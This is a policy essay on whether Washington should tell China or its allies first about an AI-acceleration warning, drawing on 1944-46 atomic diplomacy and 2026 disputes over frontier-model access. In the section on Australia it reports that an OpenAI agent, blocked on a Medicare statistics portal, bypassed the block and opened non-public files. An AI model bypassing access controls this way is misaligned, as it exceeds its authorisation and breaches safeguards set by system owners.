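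## The case for approaching the rival directly: the atomic bomb, 1944 to 1946

In the fourth order, an American official speaks to Chinese officials on Tuesday and the allies hear afterwards. The argument for telling China first is that its response matters more than any other government's. If China reacts to a Warning by speeding up its own laboratories, a promise of restraint from Britain or Japan won't stop the race. A private approach also lets Chinese leaders accept a limit without appearing to obey thirty governments.

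Washington has faced a similar choice before. Between 1943 and 1946 it shared the secret of the atomic bomb with one close ally, gave Moscow a hint, published terms with two allies, invited Moscow to talks before telling Britain, and finally took the matter to the United Nations. Diplomats recorded much of this as it happened, and some of the people involved argued about the order in which to approach other countries.

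### Bohr's argument for talking before the bomb existed

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and became an adviser to the Anglo-American bomb project. He soon concluded that Britain and the United States should raise the subject with the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. He wrote to Winston Churchill in May 1944 (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*) and to Franklin Roosevelt that September (*The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA (1944)*).

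Scientists in many countries already knew the basic physics, so Bohr expected no government to keep the weapon to itself for long. The danger from a race would outlast any advantage from having the bomb first. In 1944 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were fighting the same enemy. In an open letter that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Bohr recalled his belief that "early consultations between the nations allied in the war" could help create the trust they would need afterwards. Moscow might take a proposal as friendly advice while the bomb was still a project, but would find that harder once the government making the proposal had the weapon. The first conversations could leave out technical secrets.

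According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew how little Soviet leaders cared about telling the truth, but still thought it essential to consult them very early. If they had refused to talk, Washington would at least have learned this while it was well ahead on the bomb.

Churchill and Roosevelt rejected the idea in September 1944 at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* encloses their note of the conversation, in which they wrote that the suggestion of informing the world about "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, "is not accepted". Bohr had wanted confidential talks with one government, so the suggestion they rejected was much broader than his plan.

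*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes a third paragraph, omitted from the State Department's printed version, that calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities. Days later the American science administrator Vannevar Bush discussed Bohr with General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project. Bush recorded in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) that neither of them saw much danger that Bohr would be indiscreet about the more secret matters.

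### Britain's veto under the Quebec Agreement

Even if Bohr had convinced Roosevelt, the president would have needed Churchill's consent to tell Moscow. In the *Quebec Agreement* of 19 August 1943, the two leaders promised not to "communicate any information about Tube Alloys to third parties except by mutual consent", or to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. They also set up a joint committee in Washington with three American members, two British and one Canadian.

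Unlike NATO's Article 4, the agreement gave Britain a veto over who else heard, and Churchill was the leader most opposed to telling anyone.

A president with a Warning could give away the same freedom without noticing. Suppose London offers its experts on Monday night to check the company's records, and asks in return that neither government tell a third without the other's agreement. That would let London block the call to Beijing on Tuesday, even though the condition sounds like ordinary security practice. Bush raised a similar worry in a second memorandum to James Conant (1944), complaining that Roosevelt had negotiated with Churchill about post-war atomic relations without consulting the American advisers who had studied the question.

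### Truman's remark to Stalin

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, the day before Harry Truman, Churchill and Stalin began their conference at Potsdam. Churchill read Groves's full report on the test on 22 July, according to the diary of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editor's Note*. Two days later, after a formal session, Truman walked round the table and spoke to Stalin.

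Nobody has found an official record of the conversation. A second note by the Office of the Historian, the State Department's history office, collects four later accounts. Truman wrote that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of "unusual destructive force" and that Stalin hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, remembered Truman saying he had also told Stalin that the United States would use the bomb soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman does not mention atomic energy to Stalin in any of the four accounts. Churchill, who was watching from about five yards away, asked Truman afterwards how it had gone, and Truman replied that Stalin "never asked a question."

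Soviet spies had told Stalin about the project three years before Truman learned of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Potsdam Note*, but Truman thought Stalin had not understood his remark. A Soviet intelligence letter from about the time of the conference, published by the National Security Archive, describes the bomb's plutonium core. The remark therefore told Stalin little about the weapon, but it may have confirmed that Truman did not want to discuss it with him.

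Truman had a reason for saying so little. Another Department of Energy account explains that after the test he and his advisers were no longer sure they wanted Soviet help against Japan, because it would give Moscow a say in Japan's future. Byrnes confirmed this on American television twenty years later, saying he had wanted the war to end "before the Russians came in", according to Papers Past's *War-time Ally Mistrusted*.

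Potsdam is a poor test of telling a rival directly, because Truman neither asked Stalin for anything nor offered him anything. An American official who told Beijing only that a company's research was going unusually well would be doing the same.

### Stimson's proposal of September 1945

At Potsdam, Stimson had advised Truman to "go slowly in any disclosures" until the Soviet Union became freer, according to his July 1945 paper. By September he thought that the bomb could not force the Soviet Union to become freer, and that demanding this would only cause resentment.

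In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, dated 11 September, Stimson (1945) noted that Britain was already a partner. He warned that unless the United States invited the Soviet Union in too, there would be an "Anglo-Saxon bloc" with the bomb, and the Soviet Union would almost certainly start a secret and desperate arms race. He estimated that the Soviet Union could build its own bomb in four to twenty years, but he cared less about the exact date than about whether it would be a willing partner by then. He admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring the Soviet bomb a little sooner. But he thought it was riskier to keep negotiating about other matters with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

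Stimson wanted the United States to offer to stop improving and manufacturing bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would lock away its existing bombs if all three promised not to use one unless they all consented. The three might also share the benefits of peaceful atomic energy. Robert Patterson, who succeeded Stimson later that month, pointed out in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that none of this required Washington to reveal how it made the weapons.

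Stimson also proposed that the United States talk to the British first, then take the Soviets a proposal that Britain backed but that was "peculiarly the proposal of the United States". France and China would join after the three had agreed, and the United Nations would come last. He called this perhaps the most important point of all. He thought the Soviets would not take a group seriously if it included many small countries that had not shown their power or responsibility in the war, and that they would dislike the "loose debates" of a large conference. He also believed they would listen to the United States because everyone knew it had built the bomb.

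Stimson's plan therefore differs slightly from the fourth order. One close ally hears first, then the rival, then the wider coalition. In the Monday scenario, London would get a call on Monday night, Beijing on Tuesday, and Berlin and Tokyo once Beijing had answered. Stimson's objection to large conferences still seems sound, but his dismissal of small countries is weaker today, because a limit on AI training might fail without the Dutch and South Korean chip industries.

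### The argument in Truman's cabinet

Truman's cabinet discussed the bomb on 21 September. The minutes, the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), briefly record nearly everyone's position. Stimson said there was no secret to give away because "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present simply agreed with him, including Patterson and Dean Acheson, who was standing in for Byrnes.

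Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the opposition. He asked whether the United States should give everything and receive nothing, and recalled that the country had scrapped part of its navy between the wars and then grown complacent. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted to "carry a big stick", and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson wanted to keep the secret.

Three others preferred to wait. Julius Krug, who ran war production, accepted Stimson's view but proposed a six-month cooling-off period. John Snyder supported the delay and suggested using the bomb to find out how far other countries would cooperate.

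Vinson objected to handing over the bomb, which Stimson had not proposed, and Truman had to clarify that he was considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge. The cabinet spent the meeting on whether to share anything. The minutes record no discussion of whether to approach Moscow alone, with Britain or through a larger group, which was the question Stimson considered most important. A modern cabinet could easily make the same mistake if some members objected to "giving China our AI" when others had proposed only a phone call.

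Byrnes was in London during that meeting, but he too wanted to wait. On 10 October he told the secretaries of war and the navy that Washington must first see "whether we can work out a decent peace", according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945). James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked whether the country was going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". They had some reason to delay, since Stalin was tightening his hold on Eastern Europe and his promises were worth little. But their case depended on relations being no worse when Washington finally approached Moscow.

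### The November declaration and Moscow's reactions

Truman chose a different order from Stimson's. In October he told Congress that he would talk first to Britain and Canada, the partners in the project, and then to other countries. On 15 November, with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King beside him, he read reporters a joint declaration (Truman Library, 1945).

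The three leaders said no single nation could keep a monopoly on the weapon. They offered to exchange basic science with any country that fully reciprocated, but would share practical industrial knowledge only once there were enforceable safeguards against its military use. They also proposed a United Nations commission to work on control in stages, each building the confidence needed for the next.

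Those terms were reasonable and open to the Soviet Union. But the Soviet government had no part in writing them and heard them when the rest of the world did, so its diplomats could not suggest a change without appearing to resist a public offer.

By then Soviet officials had already shown some resentment. Time's *Heads Up* reported that the first comment in the Soviet press came from a writer in the Moscow journal *New Times*, who mocked the "atom democracy" of Americans hoping to use a monopoly of the bomb to spread their political ideas. On 6 November Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, said in a speech that no small group of countries could keep a technical secret of this size. Britain's ambassador in Moscow, Archibald Clark Kerr, wrote on 3 December that the Russians had expected their wartime allies to share the bomb, and that their disappointment had turned to anger as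 no offer came.

This is some of the best evidence for Stimson's prediction, though it is one foreign diplomat's reading of a closed society. It is also more about months of silence than about the November declaration, so it does not show that Moscow would have minded a British-American consultation that quickly led to an offer.

### Byrnes tells Moscow before London

Less than two weeks after the declaration, Byrnes approached the Soviet Union, the rival, before Britain, his closest ally. On 24 November he suggested to Molotov that the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers meet in Moscow. The British Foreign Office heard of the plan on the evening of 25 November from its embassy in Moscow. Byrnes's message did not reach Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, until the next afternoon.

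John Winant, the American ambassador in London, reported that night that the situation was serious. He wrote that Bevin and the cabinet "deeply resented" the unilateral action, and that Bevin refused to speak to Byrnes that evening or attend the conference (Winant, 1945, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant) to the Secretary of State*). Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1971 similarly shocked Japan.

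Besides the discourtesy, Bevin objected to limiting the talks to three countries. Winant (1945) reported in a second telegram, dated 30 November, that Bevin doubted three countries could settle a question meant for the United Nations, or discuss the Far East without China. If China came, Bevin added, they could not leave out France. He agreed to go only because a refusal would have looked bad to the world. *Duncan to Chifley, Makin and Evatt* (Duncan, 1945), an Australian cable from London, gives Bevin's conditions: the talks would be exploratory, Britain would not have to commit itself, and other countries would have a say later. Canada had signed the November declaration but had no seat at the talks, and London suggested that the Canadian ambassador join those on atomic energy.

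The quarrel delayed the meeting by only four days, from 11 to 15 December. But when the American ambassador, Averell Harriman, saw Molotov on 8 December, Molotov remarked on a gap of more than a week in his correspondence with Byrnes. Harriman told him that Bevin had hesitated because of possible difficulties with the French (Harriman, 1945, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the Secretary of State*). The rival therefore learned about a disagreement among the allies that Byrnes could have settled privately beforehand. Glenn Snyder later called this kind of trade-off the "alliance security dilemma", in which conciliating the adversary alarms the ally and reassuring the ally alarms the adversary.

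A second quarrel followed over the American text on atomic energy. Bevin received it just before leaving for Moscow and saw that it differed from what the three leaders had agreed in November. On 17 December he asked Byrnes to hold it back until Wednesday morning, the 19th, so that London could comment, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Conversation* (1945). Byrnes circulated it on Tuesday evening without telling him. Maloney (1945), in *Maloney to Department of External Affairs*, reported Bevin's claim that Byrnes had twice agreed to wait. The British record of the meeting on the 17th contains the request but no answer to it, so the evidence that Byrnes agreed is Bevin's own account.

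Even so, Bevin's comments had some effect. He had noticed that the American draft left out the November provision for work in stages, and Byrnes later put it back. American senators wanted the same protection, so Bevin may not deserve all the credit.

### From the December agreement to the Baruch Plan

The Moscow conference produced an agreement on atomic energy within two weeks. The Soviets put the subject last on the agenda, perhaps to show that the bomb did not frighten them, and surprised Byrnes by accepting most of the American proposal. The remaining dispute was over which body would supervise the new United Nations commission. Byrnes wanted the General Assembly, where most members were closer to Washington, while Molotov insisted on the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

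By 23 December Byrnes had agreed that the commission would report to the Council, but he refused to put it under the Council's direction. The Office of the Historian's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945) record that Bevin, the foreign secretary, then offered a compromise that would let the Council send the commission instructions "on matters affecting security". The final agreement with the Soviet Union used much the same formula, so Bevin helped Byrnes get the deal even though Byrnes had told him late.

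The General Assembly set up the commission on 24 January 1946. In March, a committee under Acheson recommended an international authority that would own or run the facilities needed to make atomic weapons. Walter Bedell Smith, the new American ambassador in Moscow, reported in April that he had seen no Soviet reaction (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946).

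The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the commission on 14 June. Acheson's committee had said nothing about punishment, to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow. Baruch added "immediate and certain" penalties for violations, and no country could veto these penalties. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite sequence, with governments banning atomic weapons first and discussing enforcement only afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto.

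Neither side changed its position for six months. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December, and the plan had failed by early 1947. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat, Arkady Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Washington never considered concessions on the plan as a whole, because it saw the bomb as its protection against Soviet troops in Europe. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, the shortest time in Stimson's range.

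### How much the order mattered

Three governments agreed in December 1945 to set up a commission, and a dozen failed in 1946 to agree on inspections, penalties and giving up the bomb. The second task was much harder, and the same three governments would probably have failed at it too, so the different outcomes are weak evidence that a smaller group can agree more easily.

The American government never tested Stimson's order of approach. By the time Byrnes reached Moscow, it had already published its terms with two allies, and he brought a procedural proposal instead of an offer to stop making bombs. Nobody knows how Stalin would have answered that offer, because the Americans never made it to him privately.

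There are good reasons to doubt that Stalin would have accepted. On 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote, he had set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. He already had intelligence about the American design, so the United States could not have won his trust by approaching him early with new information. Moscow and Washington were also in dispute over Eastern Europe, Iran and Japan, and the Soviet government was deeply hostile to foreign inspectors. Changing the order or tone of the messages would not have removed any of these problems.

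Bohr's version is harder to dismiss because he wanted to start in 1944, before Hiroshima and before most of those quarrels had become serious. Stalin would probably still have built a bomb. But he already knew about the project, so secrecy gained the Americans much less than they believed, and consulting him would have given away little. Silence also let him conclude that his allies were hiding the project from him.

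### How a warning about AI differs from news of a bomb

By September 1945 everyone knew the bomb worked, so Stimson could go straight to proposing what the three governments should do about it. An official who called Beijing on Tuesday would first have to convince Chinese officials that AI acceleration was real, using evidence from a company that Chinese experts could not inspect.

Telling China about AI acceleration would also reveal more than Stimson's approach to Moscow would have. One of the most valuable facts about the bomb was that it could be built, and the whole world learned that from Hiroshima. If Washington told Beijing that an American laboratory had nearly automated its research, Chinese companies would learn that the method works and might put far more money into it. Stimson accepted that his approach could bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. That risk is greater with AI,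 unless Chinese spies or China's own researchers have already learned that the method works.

AI acceleration also leaves less time to recover from a bad start. Stimson thought the Soviet Union would need at least four years to catch up, and the governments of 1945 could take six weeks to get from the November declaration to the Moscow agreement. Chan and colleagues estimate that the later doublings of software quality take only a few weeks each.

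In one respect, the case for telling the rival is stronger for AI than it was for the atomic bomb. Runaway AI agents could harm China without anyone in Washington intending it, whereas an American bomb endangered Moscow only if an American president decided to use it.

Washington would also find it harder to make the kind of offer Stimson had in mind. In 1945 the government owned every bomb and could have locked them away. Today a president would have to restrain a private company, and Beijing would need some way to check that the company had stopped its training run. An official who proposed a pause without a way to verify it would be asking Chinese leaders to already have the trust that Stimson hoped to build.

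## Does leaving partners out cost their cooperation?

In December 1945 Ernest Bevin refused for an evening to speak to James Byrnes, then went to Moscow and helped him get an agreement. If excluded allies usually behave like that, Washington could tell them about a Warning late and lose little, but if they don't, it may ask for Dutch export controls or British testers and get neither. Past cases show what excluded partners did, for how long, and whether they changed policy, which gives some idea of how much cooperation Washington could lose. But most of these partners also lost something besides information, such as a contract or access to an AI model, and it is hard to tell which loss angered them more.

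### Japan in 1971 and France in 2021

On 15 July 1971 Richard Nixon announced on television that he would visit China. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had arranged the trip in secret talks in Beijing the week before. Japan's prime minister, Eisaku Satō, heard only minutes before the broadcast. He had followed American policy by recognising Taiwan's government rather than Beijing's, often against pressure at home, so the news embarrassed him badly. A month later Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold and put a 10% surcharge on imports, again with almost no warning to Tokyo. The Japanese called the two events the Nixon shocks.

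Satō kept cooperating. That October, Japan co-sponsored the failed American attempt to keep Taiwan's seat at the United Nations and accepted limits on its textile exports under threat of American quotas. The security treaty survived, and the United States returned Okinawa to Japan in May 1972, as the two governments had agreed before the shocks.

Japan did change its China policy after Nixon's trip. Kakuei Tanaka succeeded Satō in July 1972, flew to Beijing in September and established diplomatic relations within days, more than six years before the United States did. The trip probably explains most of this change, since many Japanese politicians and companies already wanted ties with China and had little reason to wait once the United States had approached Beijing. A day's notice would not have altered those interests, though it would have spared Satō some humiliation. Kissinger conceded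 in *White House Years* (1979) that it would have been more courteous to send someone to Tokyo a few hours before the announcement.

In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership that would give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Australia dropped a contract worth tens of billions of dollars for twelve French submarines. The French government learned of this only hours before the announcement, and Jean-Yves Le Drian, the foreign minister, called it "a stab in the back". Two days after the announcement, Emmanuel Macron recalled his ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. France had never before recalled its ambassador to the United States.

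Joe Biden telephoned Macron on 22 September, and they agreed in a joint statement that open consultation among allies would have helped. The French ambassador returned to Washington about two weeks after his recall. By the following February the two governments were preparing sanctions against Russia together.

The quarrel with Australia lasted much longer. France announced on 6 October that its ambassador would return, but the European Union postponed a round of trade talks with Australia, and France said in a February 2022 strategy paper that it would cooperate with Australia only case by case. Relations recovered after Australia elected a new government in May and agreed in June to pay the French shipbuilder about €555 million.

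France heard from the United States and Australia equally late, so the late notice can't explain why it reconciled with the United States in weeks but took months with Australia. Australia had cancelled the contract, and Macron believed its prime minister had lied to him. Biden also quickly conceded that he had handled the matter badly. But France needed the United States more than it needed Australia, which fits the view that dependent allies protest and then cooperate.

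### Mythos and Fable in 2026

The AI disputes of 2026 were about access to models, which allies can use to find flaws in their own software. A late Warning would instead leave an ally less time to prepare. The US government also made only some of the decisions behind those disputes.

| Date | Who lacked access | Who decided | When access came |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Most European agencies, for the Mythos preview | Anthropic, though Washington opposed wider access | ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the later Mythos 5 in September |
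| 12 June | Everyone, for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | The US government barred foreigners, and Anthropic then switched both models off worldwide | After about three weeks |
| 1 September | Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, possibly at the White House's request | Britain announced access to the latest models on 12 October, without saying whether this included Mythos 5.1 |

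Anthropic held Claude Mythos back from general release because of its hacking abilities. AISI received a preview and found that Mythos was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts (TNW, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The European Commission met Anthropic four or five times but still had no access by mid-May (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic might want proven testers and fewer leaks, and that the EU's AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

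Members of the European Parliament were furious, and one demanded access "on equal terms". The Commission had not used its powers under the EU's AI Act to classify certain models as systemic risks. Instead, it responded to being excluded by Anthropic by working more closely with another American company, OpenAI, and accepting its cyber model. By the start of June, Anthropic had agreed to give ENISA access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

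On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had learned of a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic thought the problem was too narrow to justify the order. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check nationality on shared cloud systems, so it disabled both models for everyone. Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

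Washington made this decision almost entirely without its allies. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic itself had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to the proceedings in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another member defended Washington, pointing out that American companies had lost the models too.

### Plans to depend less on Washington

The cut-off gave European politicians an argument for "sovereign AI", meaning models, computing power and data under their own control. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?*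 (2026) called the order a "kill switch" that had finally become real. It recommended that public bodies favour European suppliers and that governments reserve part of their computing capacity for European frontier models.

In the Lords, the British minister cited £1.6 billion for sovereign AI, of which £500 million would go directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. She avoided criticising Washington and said export controls were a matter for the US government.

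Not all of this money can be counted as a cost of the June order, because much of the planning came first. The European Commission published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and targets about €422 billion of investment over a decade, but it has no confirmed financing plan. The minister, speaking four days after the order, was also describing programmes that already existed. The order strengthened the case for plans like these, but there is little evidence so far that it added money to them.

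Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and told The Parliament that the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. If she is right, Europe's dependence on the United States limited its attempt to reduce that dependence.

European governments also kept working with Washington while the order was in force. According to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, the EU and several of its governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, the week before the controls ended. After Washington lifted the controls, a Commission spokesman looked forward to "intensifying" the Commission's talks with Anthropic, but insisted that EU law was not up for negotiation.

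### Britain loses a test and gets it back

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it for testing beforehand, the first time this had happened with a major model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access.

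British officials were more worried in private than in public. Some suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but they had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a second-hand account of the Financial Times report. At that point, Anthropic could still have made the decision alone. In public, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

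Later that month Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American authorities judged them secure. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, wrote about the possibility that AISI would lose access to them. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied against the policy. On 12 October he announced that AISI would again see the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

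Britain did not retaliate in public and announced a deal within six weeks. Narayan used the same speech to argue that Britain should develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative made a similar point to Parliament when he asked whether Britain had "reliable, sovereign access" to frontier AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

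Washington had something to lose too. TNW reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". If ministers agreed with him, they might move AISI's money and staff to other work. Fewer people in London could then check the company's figures for the president in the Monday scenario. There is no sign of this yet, but whatever ministers decide, AISI will gradually know less about new models if it keeps missing out on them.

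### Australia hears twelve weeks late

The Australian case comes closest to one in which late notice was the only harm. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it was blocked from some information on a government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. The portal held no patient records, and Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

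OpenAI discovered in August that an OpenAI agent had breached Australia's Medicare portal. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, and said it had spent the time in between validating the facts. The agency that runs the portal took another five days to alert the national cybersecurity centre, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*.

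Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion in New York on 24 September. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and the way it gave notice was also unacceptable, ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. His government set up a taskforce to review its own handling of such incidents and whether OpenAI had broken the law. Australia also joined more than 20 countries in calling for global AI standards, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, while Trump used his UN speech to attack calls for a slowdown.

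A minor intrusion produced a serious complaint, much of it about timing and manners. But Albanese directed it at a company and didn't accuse Washington of knowing and staying silent. We can't infer from this case what Canberra would have done if a US agency had spent those weeks deciding whether to call.

### Tokyo before and after the Xi summit

The US-China talks of September 2026 are a closer test, since Washington was discussing AI risks with its rival while its allies were outside the talks. Bessent proposed the incident channel to He Lifeng on 20 September. Trump met Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, on 22 September and Xi on 24 September. Japan therefore had a chance to give its views before the summit, but after China had received the proposal.

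Takaichi moved her UN speech forward by two days to meet Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Japan’s Takaichi discuss China in meeting ahead of Xi’s US trip*. They spoke for about half an hour. A Japanese spokesman mentioned AI only as part of a technological competition that the two allies wanted to win. It's unclear whether Washington had told Tokyo about the incident channel before offering it to Beijing, or whether anyone raised it at the meeting.

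Trump called Takaichi on 26 September and explained the summit "in detail", she said in The Straits Times' *PM Takaichi says Japan, US agree to collaborate on various issues*, but she gave reporters no specifics. Jiji Press's *Japan's Takaichi Confirms Cooperation with Trump over China* suggests that she wanted to counter Chinese efforts to divide the allies. Tokyo's visible unease was about Trump and Xi both recalling that their countries had fought Japan together in the Second World War. Takaichi announced no protest and instead stressed how much the allies trusted each other, according to Fakti.bg's *Takaichi discusses Trumps meeting with Xi, Tokyo monitors rapprochement*.

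According to War on the Rocks' *Asian Reactions to Trump’s Summit with Xi*, Japanese officials mostly felt "cautious relief" after the earlier summit in May, but one economic official feared that new US-China boards on trade and investment would normalise the idea of a "G2", in which the two powers settle matters between themselves. A US-China channel on AI could add to that fear if Japan never hears what is discussed there.

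European governments do not seem to have responded publicly to the channel in a comparable way. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards in his own UN speech that month, which suggests that Britain wanted a larger part in such talks. Neither his offer nor Japan's unease is known to have led to a refusal to cooperate. Neither country had yet lost anything from the talks, so they are a weak test of how an ally reacts to hearing bad news late.

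### When an ally's protest would matter

On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains. Britain signed, although it had regained access to new models only five weeks before, and so did Australia, which had complained about OpenAI less than eight weeks before. Japan and South Korea also signed. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the partners promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. No EU country signed, although several had joined Pax Silica in June.

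The view that allies protest and then cooperate fits this record well. A simple explanation is that they have few alternatives. Nolan cites official EU figures that the bloc gets over 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had concluded they would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from governments building around the American system, but so far their cooperation with it has been much more visible.

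Still, a declaration against theft serves its signatories' own interests. After a Warning, Washington might ask allies to act against theirs, for example by asking the Netherlands to stop shipping chipmaking machines or France to pause its own laboratory's training. The best example here of an excluded ally making a real sacrifice is Japan's help over Taiwan and textiles in 1971, and American quotas were behind the help on textiles. Washington would have less leverage over the Dutch, because it can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines anywhere else.

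The length of the protest also matters. Two weeks without a French ambassador did little harm in 2021, when nothing urgent depended on him. In the Monday scenario the president has four days, so a protest of that length could outlast the decision. He can probably decide alone and repair relations afterwards if he needs nothing from allies before Friday. But if he needs a British test of the company's results or a Dutch export ban by then, telling those allies late could mean he doesn't get their help in time.

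Leaving partners out could also weaken cooperation more slowly, through their plans to build alternatives to American technology. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that unilateral control might give Washington more leverage at first but encourage allies to depend on it less over time. Most of those plans are years from producing a frontier laboratory, and many will fail. Each one that succeeds would add a government that Washington has to persuade before a pause in training could work, and that government would have less need of American models.

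## Do rivals read allied consultation as mobilisation?

Telling Britain about a Warning first may win its help, but it can also lead China to suspect hostile plans. If Chinese intelligence notices American officials flying to London, it has to guess why. The allies might be checking a company's test results, or they might be planning a chip blockade or sabotage of Chinese laboratories, and the two meetings could look the same from outside.

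### How reassuring an ally can alarm an adversary

*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) examined how a state that makes itself safer can make others feel less safe. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Glenn Snyder, 1984) applied the idea to relations between allies, with examples from Europe between 1904 and 1914.

In Snyder's account, an ally fears both abandonment, where its partner fails to help it or makes a separate deal with the adversary, and entrapment, where its partner drags it into a quarrel in which it has little at stake. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. If Britain ties itself closely to American AI policy, Washington has less reason to desert it, but Britain is more likely to end up in a fight with China over chips. Martin Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, gives the best-known case of entrapment. German support encouraged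 Austria-Hungary to make humiliating demands of Serbia in 1914, and Germany was soon at war.

Each government must also decide how firm to be with the adversary, and this choice affects its allies. Strong support for an ally may deter the adversary or frighten it. Conciliation may calm the adversary, but the ally then wonders whether its partner is about to desert it. A spiral can develop from here:

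1. Washington holds close consultations on AI to reassure London and Tokyo that it won't strike a deal with Beijing over their heads.
2. Beijing sees the group tightening, suspects that it is the target, and moves closer to Russia or speeds up its own laboratories.
3. London and Tokyo take this as proof that China is dangerous and ask Washington for firmer commitments.
4. Beijing takes those commitments as proof that it was right.

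The spiral can happen even if nobody wants a conflict. But Snyder was writing about how firmly allies support each other in disputes, and a briefing doesn't commit anyone to fight. His theory predicts that a briefing will alarm a rival only if the rival takes it as a sign of something more, so it matters how much a reasonable rival should infer from a meeting.

### How much suspicion a meeting should cause

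Suppose Beijing gives a 20% chance to a hostile American plan, such as using a lead in AI to cripple Chinese laboratories. It then learns of an emergency meeting between Washington and its allies. Beijing thinks such a meeting has a 90% chance of happening if the plan exists and a 30% chance if it doesn't, because allies also meet urgently for innocent reasons. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.)

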